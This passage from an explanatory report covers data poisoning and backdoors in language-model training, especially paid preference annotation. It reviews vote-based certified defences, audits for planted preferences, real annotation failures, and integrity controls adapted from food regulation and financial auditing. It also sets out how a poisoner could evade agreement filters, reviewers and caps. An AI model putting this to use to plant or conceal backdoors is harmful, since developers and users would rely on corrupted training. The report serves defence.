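Suppose a developer splits 2,100 items into 21 parts of 100, and the models vote 15 to 6 for answer A. Four poisoned items could at most narrow the vote to 11 to 10, so A would still win, but five could make it 10 to 11. The guarantee therefore covers up to four poisoned items, even if the developer does not know which ones they are. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee covers backdoors if the attacker plants them through the training data.

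Altering an existing item can count as two changes, because the altered version may move to a different part. Against attackers who only reverse labels, Levine and Feizi avoid this by ignoring the label when they assign an item to a part. This method suits preference comparisons, since the two answers usually exist before anyone labels them.

The guarantee varies greatly with the task. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could protect at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed items, out of about 60,000. On the kind of photographs that Dey and Islam used, they could protect at least half against nine such changes. That number rose to over 300 if the attacker could only reverse labels, partly because every model could then learn from all the photographs, ignoring their labels.

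Language models need a new vote for each word fragment, since one changed fragment affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to handle this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. In one test, they split 50,000 examples of software agents using tools among 500 small models. For the typical request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the agents call a wrong tool, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 models. The agents picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without this training.

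Training 500 models on 100 examples each takes little more computation than training one model on everything, but running all 500 to get an answer takes far more. On a single processor, the time to answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. A developer with 500 processors could run the models side by side and get the speed back, but would still have to pay for all the computation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned items were enough in its pretraining experiments. Guaranteeing an answer against that many takes a lead of at least 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. Splitting the data into small parts also makes rare subjects harder to learn, because most of the models may see no examples of them.

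A vote can protect against much more poisoning than it guarantees, because the guarantee assumes that a single bad item gives the attacker full control of a model. Ghitu and Wicker also split preference data into 20 parts, which can guarantee an answer against at most nine changed items. They then poisoned 10% of the data, far more than nine items, to make the models mention a chosen name or topic. The vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. This fits the finding that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of examples, since spreading 50 of them over 20 parts leaves each model with only two or three.

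That spread also removes the guarantee, because 50 items assigned at random would end up in about 18 of the 20 parts. A developer could instead keep each annotator's work together, such as by dividing 200 annotators into 20 groups of ten. A poisoner would then control at most one vote, however many items they submitted. This requires knowing who did the work, since someone with accounts in several groups would control several votes.

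Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, apply a similar idea to whole vendors. They train one model on each vendor's data. The models then jointly write new answers, keeping only the changes from the original model on which they agree, and the researchers train a fresh model on those answers. Only this last model goes into use, which avoids the extra computation of running several. In one test, four data sets all taught a model to classify requests, and up to three also contained bad medical advice. Even when three sets contained it, the final model classified about 87% of requests correctly and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers. One clean data set was enough because a change was kept only if all four models agreed on it.

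Requiring unanimity can also stop a model from learning harmless behaviour that most sources teach. In another test, three of four sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and the unanimous version never learned to do so. When agreement among three was enough, the joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers. But with the medical data, that looser rule led to bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three of the four sources were bad. The researchers built all these data sets themselves, so the tests do not show how much independent vendors' data would agree. Narang and colleagues also warn that one actor could defeat the method by posing as several vendors.

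### Testing the finished model

A developer can also look for the effects of poison after training. Draganov and colleagues tried several kinds of audit on Gemma models that they had poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Audits that supplied the opening words of a revealing answer for the model to continue had mixed results. Asking the model about its favourite things worked best. A second model judged the results and found something wrong in 100% of these evaluations.

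The judge also flagged 30% of evaluations of the clean model, so a single flag is weak evidence and the developer needs a trusted model for comparison. Direct questioning and the supplied openings both did much worse on models with a backdoor, which favoured Catholicism mainly when Reagan came up.

A hidden preference can depend on the instruction that precedes an auditor's question, even when nobody deliberately planted a trigger. Nief and colleagues trained a model on number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before each list, they placed an instruction that identified the model being trained as ChatGPT. When the same instruction preceded the test question, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure was 13.0% without any instruction and 0.9% with one that identified the model as Qwen, its real name. An audit should therefore include the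 exact instructions that the finished product will use. This would have revealed the preference for wolves, but it will miss a backdoor whose trigger appears only in what users type.

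## What working annotation projects have caught and missed

Accounts of real annotation projects are fairly good evidence about which checks find bad work, but weak evidence about why annotators produced it. Researchers running an experiment know which items they poisoned, but the manager of a working project sees only symptoms, such as low agreement or answers that arrive too fast, and has to guess the annotator's motive.

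### Low agreement on Brexit posts

*Brexit Means Brexit* describes one clean-up in unusual detail. The researchers measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority label for the post. They first ran trial batches of 200 Reddit posts, changing one setting at a time to see what made annotators agree, and the best trial scored 0.798. The first two full batches, of 1,000 posts each, scored 0.746 and 0.710. After the researchers replaced the work of everyone below the 25% agreement threshold described earlier, those scores rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

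Those scores exaggerate the improvement because they leave out every post on which fewer than five of the eight annotators agreed. The clean-up increased the number of such posts, raising their share of the second batch from 57% to 68%, so the 0.908 describes only about a third of that batch. Across all posts, agreement rose by about 9 points in the first batch (from 0.671 to 0.757) and 12 in the second (from 0.597 to 0.716), compared with 12 and 20 points when those posts are left out.

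A threshold of 25% is also too low to catch someone who clicks at random over many posts. Annotators chose among three labels (pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit and neither), so random clicks would match the majority about a third of the time. In the finished data set, 78% of posts are labelled "neither", 18% anti-Brexit and under 5% pro-Brexit. A worker who always clicked "neither" would therefore match the majority on most posts and pass, while one who always clicked "pro-Brexit" would fail.

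That second worker might be lazy or might want the data to exaggerate support for Brexit, and the labels would be the same either way. Laziness is more likely at ten cents for five posts, and it is the explanation the researchers give for the workers they call "malicious".

For later batches, the researchers admitted only workers who had already labelled at least 20 posts and agreed with the majority on at least half of them. If an honest annotator matches the majority 80% of the time, a poisoner who works just as well but votes against the majority on a chosen 2% of posts would match it about 78% of the time and be admitted.

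The team also tried a stricter entry test, with ten posts and a pass mark of 80%. In one trial, 11 of 47 people passed, and annotators completed only 20 of the 1,600 tasks on offer. The researchers dropped the test.

### Attention tests and written reasons

Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators while collecting their preference data set, Community Alignment. The finished data set has 3,603 annotators, about ten times as many as were removed.

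During training, about 9% of the tasks were attention tests. In one, the prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one of the answers was an essay, and the others were a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two attention tests had to leave. Annotators also had to explain their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations as low, medium or high quality. The annotators worked in groups of 500. A group could start the main job only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests and getting medium or high grades on at least 85% of its explanations.

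In the main phase, the team asked for reasons on 28% of annotations. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons and those it judged to be actively adversarial. Its examples of adversarial behaviour are copying and pasting explanations and, apparently, having an AI tool write them. These are signs of someone who wants to be paid for work they haven't done, rather than evidence that anyone was trying to change a model.

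A careful poisoner would pass the attention tests, since anyone who reads the answers can tell an essay from a recipe. Written reasons look more promising, because someone who keeps favouring one company has to justify it each time, and an auditor who read all of that person's reasons together might notice the pattern. But Zhang and colleagues wanted to record real differences in taste, so they told annotators to rely only on their own opinion. A poisoner and a sincere admirer of the company could therefore write the same explanation, and both could get a high grade for it.

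### Chatbot answers and one saboteur

For a September 2026 report on the news site 404 Media, Cox interviewed three contractors about work on OpenAI's models. Two of them said that people had been dismissed for using AI. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

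Reviewers judge by style, looking for repeated words and for punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes. Their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable and bar them from using AI themselves, even to check grammar or translate. Contractors post suspicious passages in chat channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. These accounts don't show how many of the people dismissed were innocent, or how many chatbot users went unnoticed. One contractor admitted using a chatbot, and described needing "a little boost" with work that brought no joy.

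Attention checks are unlikely to catch annotators who use chatbots. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI system built to answer online surveys passed nearly all the attention checks it was given. These checks detect people who don't read the questions, but a chatbot processes every question. If a chatbot can also annotate well enough to pass, a poisoner can use one to produce the honest work needed as cover with little effort.

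The contractor who told Cox about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose had trained models for various AI companies. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to describing a poisoner. It is an anonymous self-report, and outsiders cannot check it without the labels. If true, this was crude sabotage that targeted no particular subject and used no trigger.

Several ordinary checks could have detected it. Suppose this contractor compared two answers at a time, guessed on half of the comparisons and picked the worse answer on the rest. They would be right 25% of the time, and would pass the earlier test of 20 gold questions, with its pass mark of 14, about three times in 100,000. An attention test like the one with the science essay would probably catch them too, as would an agreement score if other people had labelled the same items. Reviewers looking for chatbot prose would miss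 them, because the contractor only chose between answers and didn't write any.

Occasional sabotage is harder to catch. If the contractor deliberately picked the worse answer on one comparison in five and answered the rest honestly, with the usual 10% error rate, they would be right 72% of the time and pass the same test 68% of the time. With a second round of 20 questions, their chance of passing both would fall below half. Regular testing with gold questions should therefore eventually catch this contractor, provided that the sabotage covers all subjects and the gold questions are hard to recognise.

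### Spam and open files at a vendor

Scale AI, a large data-labelling vendor, ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems. The annotators were supposed to be authorities in their fields. Internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described by Futurism show that between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models.

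This is a basic failure of quality control, since a reviewer can recognise gibberish at a glance. It also matters for security, because if a programme for experts lets in people who submit gibberish, its entry checks would probably not stop a competent person with a false CV. The incorrect information is harder to interpret. Most of it presumably came from people who didn't know or didn't care, but a deliberate falsehood would have ended up in the same category.

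Much bad work involves no cheating. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. It found that 87% were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those who had a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey is small and its sponsors campaign on working conditions, so the exact percentages may not hold across the industry. But errors from untrained, hurried workers also make deliberate poisoning harder to spot, and dismissing individual workers won't remove those errors.

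Another incident at Scale AI involved document access, not label quality. Business Insider found that the company ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Outsiders could edit some of the files. A newspaper story reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reported no indication that the files had led to a breach. Scale AI said it had since stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

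The editable files are more worrying than the read-only ones. If someone changed a project's instructions, checks on annotators would not reveal it. Honest annotators would follow the new version and agree with one another, so their reliability scores would stay high, and an auditor working from the same document would approve the results. Nobody is known to have done this.

### How common checks and second opinions are

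All these projects had at least some quality control, but many research projects report none. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people judged long texts written by language models. Only 22% of the papers described any procedure to ensure quality, and only 6% described filtering out bad data, for instance with attention checks. Fewer than half gave a score for agreement between annotators. Among papers that reported the number of annotators, the median was three for the whole study. If three people share the work equally, a dishonest one contributes a third of the judgments.

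A larger survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found similar results on annotator preparation. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported training annotators for 18.7% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that created new data sets, some of which are later used to train models, described their quality control more often than papers that only evaluated a model's output.

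Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers may have run checks they didn't report. Both surveys cover academic work, much of it small evaluations. Commercial vendors probably check more, since they have paying customers and dedicated reviewers. There seem to be no comparable figures for them, so outsiders mostly have to rely on statements like Mercor's.

Preference data sets rarely appear to have more than one annotator judge the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues compare their data set, Community Alignment, with two well-known earlier ones, Anthropic's (169,352 comparisons) and PRISM (27,172). In both earlier sets, one annotator judged each prompt, so neither majority voting nor agreement scores could be used to check the labels. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, and Zhang and colleagues present it as the first preference data set with this kind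 of overlap. Even there, most comparisons probably have a single label, because each conversation ran for two to four turns and annotators wrote their own prompts after the first turn, so nobody else saw the same later comparisons.

The data sets also differ in how much of the work one person did:

| Data set | Comparisons | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169,352 | 115 | about 1,470 (average) |
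| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) |

Rando and Tramèr, who worked with part of the Anthropic data, needed 212 false labels to corrupt a reward model. That is about a seventh of what the average annotator contributed to the full Anthropic data set, but more than three times what the median annotator contributed to Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues recruited thousands of people for Community Alignment to capture a range of opinions, which also limited how much of the data any one of them could corrupt. A few annotators did far more than the median, however. The busiest completed 249 conversations, each with two to four comparisons, which is enough for 212 false labels.

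### Honest people removed with the spammers

Removing more annotators to guard against poisoning can harm a data set when the filter looks only at labels. Fleisig and colleagues found that three such filters distorted the average opinion once they removed more than about 5% of annotators, often because they discarded honest dissenters. Stopping at 5% would have left at least 13 of the 19 spammers in one data set and 30 of the 40 in the other, even if every removal had been correct.

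To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. All three filters worked well against spammers who answered at random. Against spammers who always gave the most common answer, two of the three did worse than no filtering on the first data set, and all three did on the second. Such a spammer, like the worker who clicks "neither" on every Brexit post, agrees with other people more often than an honest person with unusual views does.

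The same bias could help a poisoner. Suppose the poisoner wants a model to take one side on a contested subject, and most annotators already lean that way. Annotators who would contradict the poisoner then have low agreement scores, and a strict filter removes them first. The poisoner's false labels match the majority and raise no suspicion. If the poisoner takes the unpopular side, the filter is more useful, but only if the disputed items make up enough of the poisoner's work to lower their average agreement score.

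Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as time spent and test questions with unambiguous answers. Zhang and colleagues used such questions and annotators' written reasons, so they could remove a larger share of people without penalising anyone for an unpopular preference. They may still have removed some honest annotators who wrote poor explanations or whose writing resembled a chatbot's.

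### The missing backdoor

There appears to be no public case of a targeted backdoor planted through paid annotation. The documented cases involve haste, fraud and poor security, along with one person's account of deliberately picking bad answers.

Journalists have obtained internal documents about OpenAI's and Scale AI's projects and spoken to people who worked on them. Their stories describe spam and chatbot text rather than deliberate poisoning, which is some evidence that such attacks are not common. Planting a backdoor also takes more patience than picking bad answers, and few people have much to gain from it.

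But a successful attack of this kind would leave gold scores, agreement and ordinary test results almost unchanged, so the project would have little reason to investigate. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. The chance that no attack has become public is 95% after one attack, 60% after ten, and less than 1% after 100. On that assumption, the lack of public cases is strong evidence that there haven't been a hundred attacks, but a few could easily have gone unreported. If half of all attacks became public, ten would almost certainly have produced at least one known case.

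Confidentiality makes the public less likely to learn of poisoning. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press, and a vendor that found a poisoner would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Projects also tend to lose the evidence about annotators they remove. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 data sets for their experiments, and wrote to researchers who had reported removing spammers to ask for the original labels. Only two were available with both the spammers' answers and a record of who the spammers were. Without those answers, nobody can check whether a removed annotator's errors were scattered or all favoured the same side.

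## Controls that integrity needs beyond quality assurance

Food regulators and auditors have long had to deal with people who know how the checks work. Both fields now have separate rules for deliberate harm and for ordinary mistakes.

### Lessons from milk and accounts

In 2008, infants in China developed kidney stones from formula made with contaminated milk. Suppliers had watered down the raw milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical, to hide the dilution. By the end of November, the health ministry had counted 294,000 children with urinary stones and confirmed six deaths. The usual protein test estimates protein by measuring nitrogen. AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront*, an article from a chemists' society, lists melamine as 66% nitrogen by weight. Milk protein is only about 16% nitrogen, so the test counts a gram of melamine as roughly four grams of protein.

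The nitrogen test had worked well for unadulterated milk, in which nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Gold questions and agreement scores also measure something that usually accompanies good work, and an annotator who knows what they measure can supply it without doing good work throughout. Chemists who know about melamine can test for it directly, but preference data offers no such test because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, it typically has no true label.

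US food companies must analyse ordinary hazards such as bacteria. A separate regulation, the eCFR's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), also requires them to plan for sabotage. For each production step, a company must assess how much harm a contaminant could do, how easily someone could reach the food, and whether an attacker could succeed. It must consider an attacker who works there and explain its reasoning in writing, even for steps it judges safe. Older rules relied on fences and identity checks. The new one "assumes there's already somebody on the inside", the food-safety consultant Christopher Snabes told Quality Assurance Magazine's *Defensive Strategies*, and that person could be a contractor.

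The regulation covers only attackers who intend wide-scale harm to public health, so it apparently would not apply to the melamine suppliers, who only wanted money. US rules on ordinary hazards cover adulteration for profit. An annotation project could likewise leave payment fraud to quality control and plan separately for poisoners. The melamine suppliers still caused six deaths, which is a reason not to make that division too strict.

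An annotation project can't protect its data by keeping most people away from it, as a food company can with a vat, because annotators' job is to add to the data. The project can only limit how much each annotator adds, and on which subjects.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It distinguishes fraud from error only by intent. It says that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error because people hide fraud, for instance with forged documents, and may collude to make false evidence convincing. Procedures that find errors may therefore not find fraud.

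Much of this also applies to annotation. The IAASB lists the perpetrator's skill and the small size of individual amounts among the things that make fraud hard to find, and a careful poisoner has both advantages. It also says that auditors have difficulty telling fraud from error in areas that require judgment, such as accounting estimates, and preference labels require judgment too.

Auditors have better evidence, though. They can ask the bank about a balance or the customer about an invoice, whereas nobody outside an annotation project has a second record of which answer an annotator sincerely preferred. Auditors also look mainly for misstatements large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, although they treat some small frauds as serious, such as those by senior managers. A few dozen false entries rarely change what a company's accounts show, but that many poisoned demonstrations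 can give a model a backdoor.

### Writing down the threats

A threat model is a written account of who might want to corrupt the data, what each could access and which changes would matter. The food regulation's questions are a reasonable starting point for writing one. On a preference project, an annotator can falsify their own labels, and a reviewer can approve or reject other people's. A project manager can change the instructions and the gold answers, and an engineer may be able to edit any record after delivery. Quality control mostly checks the annotators, who can each change less than people in the other roles.

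*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives examples of such documents. Each threat has a severity score and a list of possible defences. One entry covers stored data altered by an insider, or by an outsider using a developer's stolen credentials. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency and partners in other countries, also recommends threat modelling. It lists low-quality data, which it describes as "not an intentional attack", separately from poisoning, and suggests a different question to ask suppliers about each.

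A threat model takes a few people perhaps a few days. It doesn't stop attacks by itself, but a project needs one to decide which subjects to cover with gold questions and which to protect with the measures below. It doesn't cover targets that nobody thought of. Food companies must redo their analysis at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change. Annotation projects change tasks far more often, so they would need to revise their threat models more often too.

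### Verified identity

Any limit on how much one person can contribute works only if the project can tell people apart. Someone with five accounts gets five times the allowance and can vote several times on the same item. The requester needs to verify each person's identity, allow one account per person, and repeat the check during the project, since people can sell or lend an account after passing. Shared logins are a related problem, and the IAASB lists generic access to a common database among the weaknesses that people exploit to conceal fraud.

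Identity checks can fail. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify benefit claimants. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including people wearing masks or showing pictures of somebody else. According to prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driving licences through the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The count includes only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded.

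Verification also requires honest annotators to give up some privacy and excludes those without the right documents. It doesn't stop a real person with one account and a grudge, like the contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answers, though it does make it harder for that person to come back under another name.

### Limiting what one person or vendor can reach

Random assignment is probably the easiest of these controls to implement. In the earlier example, 400 of 100,000 comparisons mentioned one company. An annotator who receives 500 comparisons at random can expect to see two of those 400, and ten conspirators would see about 20 in total.

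The software must not let annotators undo this by skipping comparisons. Someone who could skip freely could find 250 comparisons about the company by looking through about 62,500. At five seconds each, that would take about 87 hours, which a determined person could manage. A limit on skips, or an alert when someone skips a lot, would guard against this.

Random assignment is less useful when few people are qualified. If only ten annotators can judge comparisons in a certain language, each will receive about a tenth of them. Random assignment also does little when annotators write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic's comparisons, because they choose the subject.

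A cap on how many comparisons each person may label covers some of these cases. If nobody may label more than 20 of the 400 comparisons about the company, a poisoner who wants to control 250 of them needs at least 12 accomplices. The project must then train at least 20 people for work that a few could have done. Caps for whole teams are also worth having, because friends may join a project together and one manager may supervise them all.

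The cap should be a number of items instead of a percentage, because in the fine-tuning experiments with backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. A cap of 0.5% would allow five items on a project with 1,000 items, but 500 on a project with 100,000. Even a cap on the number of items is of limited use for demonstrations, because a developer would need more than 5,000 writers to keep each one below 20 demonstrations on a project with 100,000. Caps by subject also don't stop a backdoor whose trigger can appear in items on any subject.

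Caps on vendors work less well than caps on people, because a developer rarely has more than a few vendors. Suppose three vendors each label a third of the 400 comparisons, and honest annotators favour the company half the time. If one vendor is corrupt and always favours the company, the company wins two thirds of all comparisons that mention it. This is half the distortion the corrupt vendor would cause if it did two thirds of the work, but the reward model would still learn a clear preference for the company.

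To detect this, the developer can send some of the same items to two vendors without telling either which items overlap. Sending all 400 to a second vendor adds 0.4% to the project's labelling. If the corrupt vendor cautiously favoured the company 70% of the time, the rate across its 133 labels would differ from an honest vendor's by about 20 percentage points. With samples of that size, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This comparison works even for preferences with no right answer, because it compares the two groups' overall preferences rather than their answers on each item.

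However, honest vendors can also lean differently, particularly if they recruit in different countries. A gap is a reason to investigate, and the developer may need a third vendor to tell which of the two is unusual. Vendors can also be less independent than they look, because if both use the same subcontractor, the same people may label both copies. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. Like voting, overlap doesn't suit demonstrations, but a second vendor can review them.

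### Independent reviewers and what they can recognise

The IAASB warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often override the controls. Annotation reviewers have some of the same power. A corrupt reviewer can approve an accomplice's false labels and reject honest ones that contradict them. The rejections are easy to overlook because the finished data set no longer contains the rejected items.

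Reviewers should not be able to choose whose work they see, and on sensitive subjects they should preferably work for a different company from the annotators. If a project assigns work at random among 20 reviewers, one corrupt reviewer would receive only about 5% of an accomplice's reviewed items. Somebody else should recheck a sample of each reviewer's approvals and rejections. Outside reviewers cost more, and they may make more honest mistakes because they know the task less well.

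The IAASB requires auditors to make some checks unpredictable, because people who know the usual procedures can hide things from the auditors. Its examples include unannounced visits, different sampling methods, and checks on accounts that auditors had considered too small to matter. A review team could do the same by sometimes reading old work, work on unimportant subjects, or the work of annotators with perfect scores.

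The earlier review calculation assumed that reviewers recognise every poisoned item they open. If they read a random share f of the items but recognise a poisoned one only with probability q, the chance that they catch at least one of n poisoned items is

$$1 - (1 - fq)^n$$

The table gives this chance for two sizes of attack.

| How often reviewers recognise poison | 250 poisoned items, 5% reviewed | 250 poisoned items, all reviewed | 50 poisoned items, 5% reviewed |
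|---|---|---|---|
| Always | over 99.99% | 100% | 92% |
| One time in ten | 71% | over 99.99% | 22% |
| One time in a hundred | 12% | 92% | 2.5% |

Reviewers read 20 times as many items in the middle column as in the first. Training them to recognise one in ten of the poisoned items they read, instead of one in a hundred, raises the chance of catching the attack from 12% to 71% without any more reading. Reviewers who recognise only one in a hundred would miss the attack 8% of the time even if they read every item.

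The formula is too optimistic because it treats the reviews of different items as independent. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with one slightly unfair answer about a company will probably find nothing wrong with the next, so the true chance of detection may be well below 71%.

Reviewers will recognise more if they see one person's answers on a subject together. A single mildly unfair answer looks like a matter of taste, but 20 from the same writer do not. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for software that detects insider threats in companies, spreads the signs of an insider over time and across different kinds of record, such as chat messages, logins and files copied on successive nights. About 100 of its 2,904 records bear on the threats, and the other 96.4% are noise. A simulated office differs from an annotation project, but the problem of combining weak signs from the same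 person is similar.

### Records and access after delivery

To gather one person's work, a project needs to know who did it. A useful record for each item would include the annotator, the time, the version of the instructions, the reviewer and every later change. Cryptography can make these records tamper-evident, so that nobody can change them without leaving a trace. Software calculates a hash for each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and includes it in the next record. To hide a change to an old record, someone would have to rewrite every later one, and the result still wouldn't match copies held elsewhere.

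In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended records of this kind in *AI Data Security*, published with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance says developers should keep a signed database of changes that people can add to but not delete from, and that whoever changes an item should sign the new version. It specifically includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as preference comparisons.

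A valid signature shows who submitted a label but not whether the annotator labeled it honestly, so the system will preserve a false label if an annotator submits one. NCSC-NZ makes a similar point about hashes, which can't detect changes made before the source published the data.

After an attack, records of who submitted each training item let a developer find everything the attacker submitted, remove it and retrain. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training items that caused it. With good records, the developer can then identify who submitted those items and find others from the same person that the technique missed.

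Storing the records takes far fewer resources than retraining. If the bad items are preference comparisons, the developer has to retrain the reward model and then repeat the reinforcement learning that used it, starting from a saved copy of the language model from before that stage. Further training on top of the poisoned model would take less compute, but as the decontamination experiments showed, it does not reliably remove a backdoor. A developer who uses partition-based training needs to retrain only the models whose partitions contained the bad items.

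The records also contain sensitive information about annotators. A vendor can keep the names and give the developer a code for each person, which is enough to trace and remove that person's items. But the developer then relies on the vendor to use one code per person, and a corrupt vendor could spread one person's work over many codes.

None of these checks on annotators prevents an engineer from editing the labels after delivery. The NSA advises whoever receives the data to protect it against insiders from the moment it arrives. Before each training run, the software should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database. It also makes sense to bar anyone who can edit labels from approving them for training. The same protection should cover gold answers and instructions, including files like those that outsiders could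 edit at Scale AI.

Restricted access slows researchers who are used to correcting data themselves. It also can't stop two people with the right permissions from colluding.

### Trials with harmless planted items

A project can test its controls by planting harmless items that resemble poison, such as answers that consistently praise a company that does not exist. Only a few people should know about the trial, and they must tag the items so they can remove them all before training. NIST describes a related method in privacy research, in which researchers add artificial, easily recognised examples called canaries to training data to measure how much a model memorises.

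Such a trial can measure q, the share of poison that reviewers recognise. But if reviewers read 5% of the data, the project would have to plant about 600 items for them to open 30. Putting 30 directly into the review queue is easier.

Thirty items is still a small sample. If reviewers recognise three of them, the best estimate of q is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. With 250 poisoned items and a 5% review, the chance of catching at least one would then be between 22% and 97%. The project can narrow this range by pooling results from several trials.

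The planted items also let the organisers test what happens after a reviewer catches one. They can check whether anyone asks for a list of everything the imaginary annotator submitted, and time how long the list takes to produce. The main weakness of a trial is that its poison can only be as subtle as the organisers can write. A real poisoner may write subtler poison, and reviewers who learn to spot praise for invented companies may get no better at spotting anything else.

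### Responding to a suspect label

When quality control finds a wrong label, someone usually corrects it and moves on. This is sensible for honest mistakes, because correcting one takes little effort and the next one will probably be unrelated. But if a poisoner planted 250 items, correcting one leaves the other 249 in the data and overwrites the original version of the item that exposed the attack.

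The IAASB takes the opposite approach to fraud. Because fraud involves a motive or an opportunity, it says, a single instance is unlikely to be isolated. Auditors who find one have to reconsider evidence they had previously accepted, including the possibility that several people colluded. An annotation project could adapt this as follows:

1. Save the original label, its record and the instructions in force at the time, before anyone corrects it.
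2. Hold back all of that annotator's work from training until the investigation ends.
3. Read the annotator's other items on the same subject together, then a sample of the rest.
4. Check the reviewers who approved the work, and any accounts that share a device or payment details.
5. If the pattern looks deliberate, remove the annotator's items, find every model trained on them, and retrain or test those models.
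6. Work out which control failed, and keep the file even if the annotator turns out to be innocent.

A project can't investigate every error, because at a 10% error rate, 100,000 comparisons contain about 10,000 honest mistakes. It makes more sense to investigate only when errors on a sensitive subject all favour the same side.

Chance can also produce that pattern. Suppose 200 honest annotators each make five errors on a subject, and each error is as likely to help a certain company as to hurt it. About six of the annotators will err in the company's favour all five times. With ten errors each, the expected number drops to 0.2. Five errors in the same direction justify reading more of an annotator's work, but not dismissing the annotator.

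The project may never learn the motive, and often doesn't need to. Auditors decide whether they can rely on the accounts, not whether fraud has legally occurred. A developer can similarly leave out labels it doesn't trust without accusing anyone. But annotators lose income if the project suspends them, so those under investigation should be able to explain their choices and return to work if the explanation holds up. Telling them immediately could let a real poisoner warn accomplices, which is a reason to save the evidence first.

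Vendors have to take part in these controls because they often hold the annotators' names and activity logs. NCSC-NZ recommends putting security requirements into contracts and making sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. Without a reporting requirement, a vendor that catches an annotator poisoning data may dismiss that person without telling the customer, who would still have the poisoned data.

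### Quality tools worth keeping

Much of what quality control already does is also useful here, with some changes:

| Quality tool | What stays the same | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry tests | Test whether people can do the task | Verify identity as well, and repeat that check later |
| Gold questions | Mix known answers into ordinary work | Cover every subject in the threat model, and follow up a single miss on those subjects |
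| Redundancy and agreement | Collect several labels per item | Calculate agreement by person and subject, and get some of the labels from another vendor |
| Reliability scores | Find careless annotators | Score sensitive subjects separately, and never exempt people with high scores from review |
| Review | Have a second person read the work | Choose reviewers at random, and show them one person's work on one subject together |
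| Timing and click records | Find people who rush | Also look for skipping and shared accounts, and keep the records after someone leaves |

Most of these changes take little extra work because the project already collects the data. For example, calculating agreement by subject requires no new labels if multiple annotators already label the same items on that subject.

### Official guidance and what developers disclose

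NSA and its partners devote most of their advice to protecting data from alteration in storage and transit. Their ten general practices include encryption, access controls and digital signatures, but none covers how to assign work or how much data one contributor may supply. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, which may explain the gap.

Some of its advice on poisoning fits careless errors better than a targeted attack. It lists data quality control as a defence and suggests removing statistical outliers. It also suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, as long as the poisoned examples are few. But extra clean data barely helped against the backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments.

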